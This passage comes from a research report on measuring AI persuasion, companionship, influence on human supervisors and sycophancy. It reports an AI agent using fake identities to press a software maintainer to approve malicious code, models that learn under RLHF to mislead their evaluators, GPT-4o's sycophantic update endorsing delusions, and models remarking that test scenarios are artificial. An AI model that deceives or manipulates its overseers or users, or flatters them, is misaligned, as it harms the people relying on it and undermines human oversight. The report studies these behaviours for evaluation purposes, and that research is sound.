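These studies recruited British adults who were willing to chat for pay, so they cannot measure susceptibility in children, people in a mental health crisis, or people who would never volunteer for such a conversation.

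### A month with a friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines Gausen's point about length of contact in a longer trial. In it, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to it once and answered questions a month later.

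To vary how much the model behaved like a friend, the researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to warmth, humour and claims of personal experience, and they added or subtracted it in measured amounts. This produced five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, from cold and formal to very affectionate. The researchers also assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or politics, and gave some of the models access to the person's earlier conversations.

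People liked the warmer versions more at first. They also found them more engaging, but that advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 over the month. Warmth still left people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in AI companionship in future. The effects on attachment were strongest for the moderately warm versions, and the most affectionate one put people off. A month of warm conversations had no detectable effect on loneliness, anxiety or general well-being.

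In 23% of participants, attachment grew while enjoyment declined, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency. This figure includes people who talked to the cold versions, and the classification is based on the direction of two trends over a month, not on harm. Warmth itself had a smaller effect, with roughly one extra person showing this pattern for every 23 who had a warm model instead of a cold one. Among people who had a warm model and also discussed personal matters, there was one extra for every 11.

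Kirk and colleagues also surveyed the participants beforehand about their use of AI for companionship or emotional support. A third had used it this way in the past year, most of them with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Younger people were more likely to have done so, and heavy AI users were far more likely. The survey doesn't show whether these groups, who are the most exposed, would also be harmed most.

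### The deception game

AISI's work on deception comes closest to a test of trait inference. Its research agenda describes a game in which a "detective" chats with a "target", who has been told either to be honest or to deceive, and tries to work out the target's gender. An AI can play the detective, who has to infer a fact about someone who may be lying, or the target, who may have to mislead someone alert to deception.

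Gausen reports that 16,000 people took part in AISI's deception games, and that they had an incentive to withhold information if their partner was an AI. She describes the models as superhuman at extracting secrets. She gives no scores and does not name the models in her talk, and no full paper on the games appears to be public, so we cannot tell how large the advantage was. We also cannot tell whether the models asked better questions, passed as human, or guessed better from the answers, and only better guessing would be trait inference.

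### What the small effect of personal information means

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using personal information. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included such information, or gave it to the reward model used to choose the replies. The last two methods also used nine other details, such as age, education and party. On average, personal information added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

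A persuasion score can therefore rise even when user modelling does not improve. The newer GPT-4o scored 3.5 points higher than the older one, and the increase in factual claims is enough to explain much of that gain, even if the model understood the listener no better.

Persuasion tests can miss an improvement in a model's ability to infer facts about people. Suppose a new model can tell from three messages that a man is in his fifties, votes Labour and worries about his pension, while the previous model could not. Even if the new model uses these details as well as the models in AISI's study used the details they were given, its persuasion score might rise by less than half a point. AISI needed tens of thousands of conversations to measure an effect that small, and an experiment with a few hundred people would almost certainly miss it.

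But the 0.43 points measure only what the model gains from receiving personal information in advance. Models without this information still read everything the participant wrote over about seven exchanges, and could adapt to it. The reward model also predicted choices in a simple way, since its job was to foresee how listeners would react, and with open models it added five times as much as personal information did. It may mostly have learned what works on people in general. To find out how much a model gains from reading one particular person, researchers could compare it with a version that gives the same arguments whatever the person says.

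Other studies, including one of the two donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, have found larger benefits from personal information, but they do not necessarily contradict AISI's result. A message tailored in advance is compared only with a generic message, whereas a chatbot without personal information can ask questions. Donations are also actions, and the petition experiments suggest that results about opinions may not carry over to actions. Hackenburg and colleagues list personalisation among the questions that researchers should retest by measuring behaviour.

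The month-long trial supports the idea that personal information adds little, at least to attachment. Access to earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, and had mostly no effect on attachment. People rated the model's memory of them at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without, and access made them see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend. But even without access, people felt that a warm model was more personalised than a cold one, so a user's impression that a chatbot knows them is poor evidence of what it knows.

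A profile probably adds very little when a chatbot argues about politics with a stranger. There is much less evidence on whether a profile helps a chatbot sell something, run a scam or advise someone who has used it for a year, and these are the cases where a developer or a criminal is most likely to have personal data.

### Whether any of this is regular

The AI Security Institute's research agenda mentions testing models before release in its sections on cyber misuse, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. The section on human influence mentions only user studies and surveys, although one of its aims is to inform developers and governments about how persuasive and deceptive abilities are growing. An April 2026 copy of the institute's list of posts from its human influence team has three since September 2024, all about research studies rather than particular model releases.

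None of the four papers sets a level at which a model would be too persuasive to release, and AISI does not appear to have published an influence result as part of a release decision. AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and aims, so it may do more in private. It has called for monitoring persuasion in future models.

AISI measures persuasion regularly but without a threshold, which is the second level of monitoring. Since July 2025 it has published results for several generations of models, using British participants, similar conversations and largely the same instructions to present facts. These results are only roughly comparable over time because the issues and participants changed. AISI's published work on deception, companionship and personal information is at the level of one-off studies.

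One test in the companionship paper would be easy to repeat for every release because it needs no human participants. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and GPT-4.1 scored how much each model sought a relationship with the user. The average score rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The test measures the models' propensity to seek relationships, and the trial with people gives some idea of how a model with a given score affects users.

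Other governments' institutes have also published work related to influence, but the clearest examples test models rather than people. In its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation counted how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Japan's institute includes preventing misinformation and manipulation in its 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety. In a joint exercise in July 2025, institutes including those of Japan, Singapore and South Korea tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. These tests do not replace experiments with people, because a model that repeats propaganda or assists a fraud may still fail to convince anyone.

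The EU AI Office could compare developers without recruiting participants, because signatories of the Code of Practice have to send it their assessments of harmful manipulation.

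## Tests of AI influence on the people who supervise it

An AI system can influence the people responsible for checking it. A rater scores a model's answers, and the developer trains the model on the scores. A programmer reviews code that a model wrote. An official approves or blocks the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps by itself. If the system persuades one of these people to drop a correct objection, the check fails even though a human was in charge of it.

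AISI's experiments measure the average change of opinion among thousands of strangers, which suits a threat that depends on reaching many people. A company may have only a handful of people who approve an agent's actions, so the public average is a poor guide to how they will respond. Their training should make them harder to mislead. Seeing the same system every day can teach them its weaknesses, but a long run of good work can also lead them to stop looking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one of the 12 regular AI users interviewed described checking a system's work at first and then leaving it alone once it was doing well.

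A single wrong approval may also cause serious harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that an agent's mistakes can be damaging or irreversible, and argues that people can't reliably catch them by reviewing outputs alone.

### Counting abandoned correct judgements

Tests should measure how often people abandon a correct judgement after receiving the system's advice, compared with how often they do so without advice. Agreement with the AI is a much poorer measure because high agreement can result from either good advice or over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that adding explanations changed how much developers agreed with an AI's reviews, but more agreement would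 be an improvement only where the AI was right.

Suppose a reviewer judges whether each of 100 code changes is safe and gets 75 right. She then sees an assistant's advice and decides again. The assistant is right about 20 of the 25 changes she misjudged and wrong about 10 of the 75 she judged correctly. On the other 70, she and the assistant agree. The table shows how she might respond to two such assistants.

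| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before advice | 75 | 75 |
| Wrong judgements corrected | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Correct judgements abandoned | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct after advice | 83 | 83 |

Both assistants raise her accuracy by eight points, but she abandons correct judgements four times as often with A. If similar reviewers who look at the same ten changes again without advice also abandon one correct judgement, then B's advice did no measurable harm, while A's raised the rate of abandonment by 30 percentage points. If all four reversals with A were approvals of dangerous code, they could easily outweigh the twelve corrections, so a test should also record whether each mistake was a wrong approval or a wrong rejection, and how serious it was.

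Even B's rate would be too high if one bad approval were enough to cause a disaster. Over ten such cases, a 10% chance of giving way each time means a 65% chance of at least one bad approval, assuming the cases are independent.

People who have already written down an answer, as in the first method, may be more reluctant to change it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a method that avoids this possible problem by comparing people who receive advice with a control group who don't. If 80% of the control group reject a change that the AI recommends, but only 60% of the advised group do, the advice won over a quarter of those who would otherwise have rejected it.

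### Raters and training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly or, more often, that an automated system predicts they would rate highly. Wen and colleagues used it on two small models, one that answered questions about long texts and one that wrote programs.

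Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python then judged the models' answers to 250 questions in each area. The readers had three minutes per answer, the students had ten, and both earned more for correct verdicts. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after this training. The table shows how many wrong answers they accepted.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
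|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted human verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing simple checks like those people write | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. Evaluators spent about as much time on the answers as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behaviour, since nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone.

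The models were small even for 2024, and longer deadlines might have helped the evaluators. The evaluators also did not judge each question on their own first, so the experiment could measure how often they accepted wrong answers but not how often they abandoned correct judgements. Still, the result matters for any developer that uses human ratings to both train and test a model, because the scores may rise when the model has only become better at convincing raters. The same kind of training may also teach a model to agree with its users.

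### Doctors who were right before they saw the advice

Medical studies come closer to measuring AI's influence on its supervisors, because doctors often answer once alone and once with AI. The doctors are taking advice about a patient rather than auditing the system, but they still decide whether to act on its output.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered, saw the answer and sources given by an AI system called CORA, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

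In 48 cases the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35%). The other six reversals must have been among the 473 cases where CORA was also right, so people sometimes drop a correct answer without being given a wrong one. Every physician saw CORA's answer before the second attempt, so the study can't show how many of the 17 reversals would have happened anyway. The number is probably small, since physicians so rarely dropped a right answer when CORA agreed with them. However, those questions may have been easier, and CORA's agreement would have discouraged physicians from changing their answers.

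The physicians also judged whether CORA's sources supported its answer. They gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported a wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The sources may not have caused the reversals, because a physician who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. But the gap is large, and suggests that showing sources is not a sufficient safeguard against wrong advice.

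Other medical studies report much lower rates, partly because they divide by a different total. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. They abandoned a correct estimate after wrong advice in about 7% of the assisted judgements. The equivalent figure for Chanda and colleagues is about 2% (17 reversals in 736 decisions). Time pressure did not make reversals more common in the pathology study, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

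*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that doctors lost accuracy after AI advice in 0.6% of 5,264 observations. The AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, and doctors adopted a harmful wrong answer from it 12 times, which is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those where the AI was wrong. Even very deferential users will seldom be misled by a system that is rarely wrong, so the rate across all observations is weak evidence of how well people would resist a system that was wrong more often.

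Training helps people resist wrong AI advice but doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The wrong suggestions did less damage than these gaps imply, because correct suggestions presumably raised the higher figures.

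*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching, and included a control group that saw no AI suggestions. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made significantly more mistakes than the control group, which is good evidence that the suggestions caused errors. When participants saw only the AI's verdict, tutors were wrong on 66.0% of these questions and members of the public on 75.5%.

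### People who supervise agents

A supervisor can approve something dangerous because the AI system talked them out of an objection, or because they never noticed anything wrong. Studies of AI agents mostly measure supervisors' failures to notice problems.

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 Python programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The programmers had been told that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A developer therefore can't rely on asking supervisors whether they feel in control.

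Programming skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with agents. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small. Programmers who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The numbers are small, but they suggest that vigilance fades quickly after a failure. However, the share of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Regular feedback may therefore make supervisors better over time, even if routine success makes them less careful.

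People also approve actions without any persuasion. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action individually let about 40% of these through, although the prompts described the actions without recommending approval. Among participants who had set rules in advance, about 60% went through, mostly because they had chosen to be asked each time and then said yes. Some participants may have wanted the extra actions. Without a control, a tester might wrongly attribute approvals like these to the agent's influence.

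Two studies found no clear evidence that better interfaces help people judge an AI's work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was wrong a quarter of the time. In a condition with a richer interface, people followed more of the correct advice than in another condition (77.4% versus 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% versus 43.8%). The study found no sign that richer interfaces helped people tell right advice from wrong.

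An unsure supervisor can also decline to decide and ask for help, but AI advice may make this less likely. In the five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could consult an AI that was usually wrong almost stopped saying they didn't know. Without a reward for accuracy, they answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI. Paying for correct answers made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI. The paid condition is probably the better guide to professional supervisors, who have something to lose from a mistake.

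### Deliberate steering and what developers test

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong but had no reason to prefer one decision over another. If people abandoned their own judgements at the same rate when advised by a model pursuing a goal, whether its own or one someone had given it, the danger would be greater because the mistakes would serve that goal. A high rate in an ordinary advice study shows that people are vulnerable to such influence, but not that a model would exploit it.

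Anthropic has tested its models for the ability to steer human decisions. In its Gemini 3 Pro safety report, Google DeepMind lists "decision sabotage" as one of three ways a misaligned model could cause severe harm. The report assesses this risk through tests of the model's own abilities, which can't measure how often a human supervisor would give in to the model's influence.

AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes an agent's attempt to influence a person outside the laboratory. During a test of cyber abilities, the agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project, who decides which changes to accept, to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, but AISI had given it internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it is still unclear how far the agent believed the situation was real. AISI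 found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The incident doesn't show how often other maintainers would refuse.

There is no clear public evidence that any developer uses human participants to test each release for influence on supervisors. Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments recruited members of the public rather than people who approve a model's work. Other developers may test influence on supervisors privately, or report the results under headings such as sabotage. The published tests of this influence are mostly one-off studies by academic researchers.

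## Sycophancy tests as indirect evidence of user modelling

An AI system can also fail people through sycophancy, which means flattering them or agreeing with them when they are wrong. Sycophancy is relevant to user modelling because a model can tell people what they want to hear only by responding in some way to what they appear to believe. Some developers already publish sycophancy scores, but the evidence suggests that these can't replace tests of trait inference because they don't track how accurately a model understands its user. A model can flatter people without knowing anything about them, or understand them well and still disagree.

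### How the tests work

Most sycophancy tests give the model a user who is wrong or has a strong opinion, and check whether the model agrees with the user.

| Test | Sample item | What counts as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Answer change | A user asks which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and adds that he thinks it is nitrogen | The model says nitrogen, although it says hydrogen when nobody gives a hint |
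| Paired conversations | Two users ask about UFO sightings; one believes in aliens and the other doesn't | The two replies differ substantially |
| Validation of delusions | Over many messages, a user insists that he has discovered a revolutionary formula | The model confirms the belief instead of correcting it |
| Social sycophancy | A user describes a quarrel and asks whether he was wrong | The reply doesn't suggest that he did anything wrong |

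xAI uses the first three tests. It took the answer-change test from Anthropic and made the paired conversations from real questions to its models. For delusions it runs an automated audit with a tool built on Petri, which Anthropic released. Testers write a short scenario, the tool develops it into a detailed situation that puts the model under pressure, and the testers record how often the unwanted behaviour appears. An audit can let a false belief build up gradually, which a single question cannot. But the model may notice that the situation is artificial and behave better than usual. Grok 4.20 remarked on this possibility in about 9% of xAI's audits.

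The formula in the table is an illustration, since xAI did not include its scenarios in the card. It is based on a real case, mentioned in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), of a ChatGPT user who became convinced of such a discovery over 300 hours of conversation.

Jain and colleagues tested social sycophancy with ten posts from a Reddit forum whose members judge who was in the wrong in a quarrel. The forum had sided against the poster in all ten. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite the posts as questions that any student might plausibly ask. GPT-4o then judged the replies by a lenient standard, passing any reply that suggested any fault at all. Its judgements matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample.

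In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) labelled the claims in 3,298 test messages by how well the evidence supports them, and counted agreement as inappropriate only where the claim called for correction or doubt. Their automated grader matched human judgements on about 92% of examples.

### Conflicting results for Grok 4.20

The table shows xAI's results for Grok 4.20 and two earlier models. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several agents working together. Lower values are better throughout.

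| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20, single agent | Grok 4.20, several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer change | 7% | Not reported | 4% | 3% |
| Paired conversations | 36% | Not reported | 35% | 38% |
| Validation of delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% | Not reported |

Grok 4.20 looks clearly less sycophantic than Grok 4 on the answer-change and delusion tests, and about the same on the paired conversations. xAI credits its training against sycophancy for the improvement on delusions. A developer that published only one test could report that sycophancy had nearly halved (answer-change) or had not improved (paired conversations).

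The improvement in answer change may also be less reliable than it looks, because xAI has defined Grok 4's 7% in two ways. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) defines it as the average relative change in accuracy when the user adds a misleading hint, while the later card defines it as the share of answers that change. If a model gets 80% of questions right without hints, a 7% relative fall lowers its accuracy to about 74%, but more than 6% of its answers may have changed, since some wrong answers can change too. Unless xAI recalculated the old figure, the two percentages being compared measure different things.

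The paired conversations have a different weakness, which is that some of the differences counted in the 35% could be harmless. A reply to someone who believes in aliens might reasonably spend longer on the evidence for them, and a reply to a sceptic might explain why people report sightings. A judge could find these replies substantially different even if both were accurate. Models also tend to vary their answers to the same question, and xAI doesn't report how often two replies differ when the user's belief is the same.

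Still, of the three tests, the paired test is the most informative about user modelling because it measures how much the reply depends on the user. xAI's training seems to have made Grok better at sticking to a correct answer without making its replies less dependent on what the user believes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy when the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version,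 which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of how an update made a model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings probably made this worse because they can favour agreeable replies.

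Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human judgements in which people had chosen between replies. In the collection with the largest effect, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In another, the two figures were almost equal. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, which suggests that people don't just reward flattery.

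Training can enlarge a small bias of this kind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama model with automated judges. Some judges rewarded a value such as supportiveness, and others rewarded its opposite. The two groups of models differed in inappropriate agreement by 0.3 percentage points after ten training steps and by 3 points after 1,000. The researchers chose values because they were likely to produce this result, so it shows that the mechanism exists but not how common it is.

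OpenAI's existing checks did not detect the problem. The new version did well on fixed sets of questions. The small group of users who tried it liked it, but a trial that measures whether people like the replies is badly suited to detecting flattery. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overrode them because of the positive user trial. The company later called this the wrong decision.

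OpenAI then promised these changes to its release process:

- sycophancy tests before each release;
- the power to block a release over behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if user trials look good;
- in some cases, an early test phase for users who volunteer to give feedback;
- more weight for the impressions of hands-on testers.

OpenAI did not say what sycophancy score would stop a release. Still, the change gave sycophancy a more formal role in its decisions than persuasion, which it had removed from its *Preparedness Framework* that same month.

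### Scores for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, quotes the scores. On fixed prompts that resemble real conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, and the reasoning version did better than both. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The fall in real conversations is more convincing, since OpenAI's fixed tests had also looked fine before the April update.

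OpenAI has given sycophancy less prominence since then. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, has no sycophancy section, although OpenAI may count some sycophantic replies under other headings, such as misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports improvements in simulated conversations about mental health and emotional reliance. A flattering model would probably do badly in those conversations, but the score measures the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, not how often the model agrees with users.

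Developers write their own prompts and grade their own models, so OpenAI's 0.052 and xAI's 4% are not comparable. Outside studies allow a fairer comparison because they give every model the same questions. On the Reddit quarrels, Jain and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest any fault in 30% of replies, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 36%, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 41% and GPT-4.1 Mini in 73%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.2% to 48%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the figures are a better guide to the spread between models than to current products.

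### Memory and user profiles

Most sycophancy tests use a new conversation, but many chatbots now carry information about the user from one conversation to the next. In its account of the April update, OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Two later studies provide some evidence of a broad effect.

Jain and colleagues had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models about the Reddit quarrels again, this time giving the models either a student's past conversations or a short profile based on them.

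| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with past conversations (points) | Change with a profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |

The profile had a larger effect on three of the models than the conversations it summarised did, even though it contained less information. This is probably because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which these models may have treated as an instruction to take the user's side.

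Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented users for tighter control. They wrote each test message to elicit inappropriate agreement with one particular user, then placed a one-paragraph profile of either that user or a different one before the message. The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while a different user's profile made little difference. The matching profile increased agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the test message, so a test that places them together may overstate the effect in ordinary use.

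Both studies found that information about the user can increase sycophancy, and that the size of the increase depends heavily on the model. Neither study tested the memory systems in commercial products, and the developers of those products reveal little about how the systems select and present stored information.

### Whether high sycophancy shows strong user modelling

The case for using sycophancy as a proxy for user modelling starts from the correct observation that models respond to signs of what a user wants. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. The contrast between the right profile and the wrong one also shows that the details of the profile matter. However, this does not necessarily mean that a model which flatters people more is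 better at working out what they believe.

Sycophancy doesn't by itself show that a model has inferred anything about its user, because most sycophancy requires little or no inference. The user who suggests nitrogen has already told the model what he believes, so the model doesn't have to work it out. In the test based on quarrels, a model that told every user they had done nothing wrong would get the worst possible score without distinguishing one user from another. The flattering version of GPT-4o praised almost any idea, which also requires no knowledge of the user.

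Agreement can rise even when the context contains no information about the user. Jain and colleagues gave models unrelated conversations on factual and writing tasks in place of the student's own. Sycophancy rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. In the other study, a conversation with a different invented user raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, but a long series of maths and science questions slightly lowered it.

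Some sycophancy is evidence of a poor user model. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, includes questions about things that the user never told the chatbot. For example, a user might ask for restaurants like the ones he described after his trip to Lisbon, but he has never mentioned Lisbon. A chatbot that answers as if he had is being sycophantic, and it is also wrong about what he has told it.

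The best direct evidence comes from Jain and colleagues' study, in which students rated how accurately two models had described their personality and politics. More accurate descriptions of personality were not associated with more sycophantic advice. The sample was small and most descriptions were at least somewhat accurate, so the study could have missed a moderate link.

The result was different for politics. The models explained ten policy topics without being told the student's views, and the students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own position. The explanations moved closer to a student's position only when the model had described that student's politics accurately. Ratings were a quarter to half a point higher, on a four-point scale, when the description was very accurate than when it showed no understanding. Part of this difference may come from students who rate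 everything generously, since the same students rated both the descriptions and the explanations. But the result makes sense, because a model has to infer an unstated view before it can slant an explanation towards it. This kind of test is therefore much better evidence of user modelling than one in which the user states a belief.

### Whether low sycophancy shows weak user modelling

A model can predict what a user wants to hear and still give a different answer, just as a doctor can know that a patient hopes for antibiotics and refuse to prescribe them. A non-sycophantic answer therefore doesn't show that the model misjudged what the user wanted.

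Developers train models to avoid sycophancy. xAI, for example, uses a language model to judge how bad an undesirable behaviour is, and lowers the reward for responses that show it. This trains Grok to avoid sycophantic replies, but does not directly train it to stop inferring what the user believes. Other parts of training probably preserve that ability, because it is also useful for tasks such as choosing an explanation the user will understand.

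In a simpler demonstration, the Grok 4 card reports that the model became less sycophantic after xAI added instructions to the system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation. Such instructions change how the model uses its abilities without changing its weights, so Grok 4 had two different sycophancy scores with the same underlying ability to infer what users believe.

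The results for profiles support the same conclusion. GPT-4o Mini, a small and fairly old model, reacted most strongly to a user's profile, while the much more capable Claude 4.6 Opus hardly reacted. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at understanding people, so differences in training are a more plausible explanation, although neither model was tested separately on how well it understood the user.

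*GPT-5s Are Alive* argues that training against sycophancy could eventually teach models to flatter people in ways they don't notice, although it accepts that the subtler behaviour is a large improvement in the short term. No published result shows that training has had this effect. If it did, sycophancy scores would fall while user modelling improved, because unnoticed flattery has to suit the person. A falling score can't rule this out, since graders can only mark down flattery they recognise.

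Training against sycophancy might weaken a model's inference of users' opinions as well as its tendency to agree with them, since a model that never gains anything from tracking those opinions could stop doing so. A sycophancy score cannot show whether this has happened, because it would fall whether the model stopped inferring opinions or only stopped deferring to them.

### An experiment to separate them

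Researchers could settle the question by measuring inference and sycophancy separately, in the same model and with the same users. The two profile studies already contain most of the parts. An experiment might work as follows:

1. Several hundred people share a few weeks of their chatbot conversations and fill in a questionnaire about 20 beliefs, including some common mistakes. The researchers delete every passage in which someone states one of these beliefs outright.
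2. To test inference, the researchers give a model one person's conversations and ask it to predict that person's answers. They repeat this with a stranger's conversations. The difference in accuracy shows what the model learned from the right person's conversations, beyond what it could guess about people in general.
3. To test sycophancy, they start again with the same conversations and ask the model about each topic, without asking for a prediction. They record how often it endorses the person's mistaken beliefs, again with the right person's conversations and with a stranger's.
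4. They repeat both tests on versions of the model from before and after its training against sycophancy. If the developer won't supply these, they can compare an instruction to please the user with an instruction to ignore the user's opinions.

The questionnaire is a better test than asking people whether a model's description of them is accurate, because people may accept a vague or flattering description. Real participants are also better than invented ones, whose beliefs may fit a stereotype that the model can guess.

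The table gives invented results for a model before training and for two possible outcomes afterwards. The first figure in each cell is the result with the right person's conversations, and the second is the result with a stranger's.

| Version | Beliefs predicted correctly | Mistaken beliefs endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75% / 55% | 30% / 12% |
| After training, inference intact | 75% / 55% | 11% / 10% |
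| After training, inference weakened | 57% / 55% | 11% / 10% |

An ordinary sycophancy test would show a fall from 30% to 11% in both outcomes. Only the predictions show that in one outcome the model still has as much information about its users as before.

The main difficulty is that a model may decline to guess. In Jain and colleagues' study, models often refused to infer a student's politics. Researchers should count refusals separately from wrong answers and then try other methods, such as describing the user as an unnamed third person or looking for a belief about the user in the model's internal activity.

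## What companies measure after release

Sycophancy tests mostly use prompts that testers have written or selected. Once a model is in use, its developer can also examine real conversations, and OpenAI says many manipulation risks are best handled this way. Its monitoring tools include automated classifiers, human review and investigations of suspicious accounts. Developers' published results cover organised misuse, users' emotional reliance on chatbots, and conversations that may weaken users' judgement.

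### Influence operations and scams

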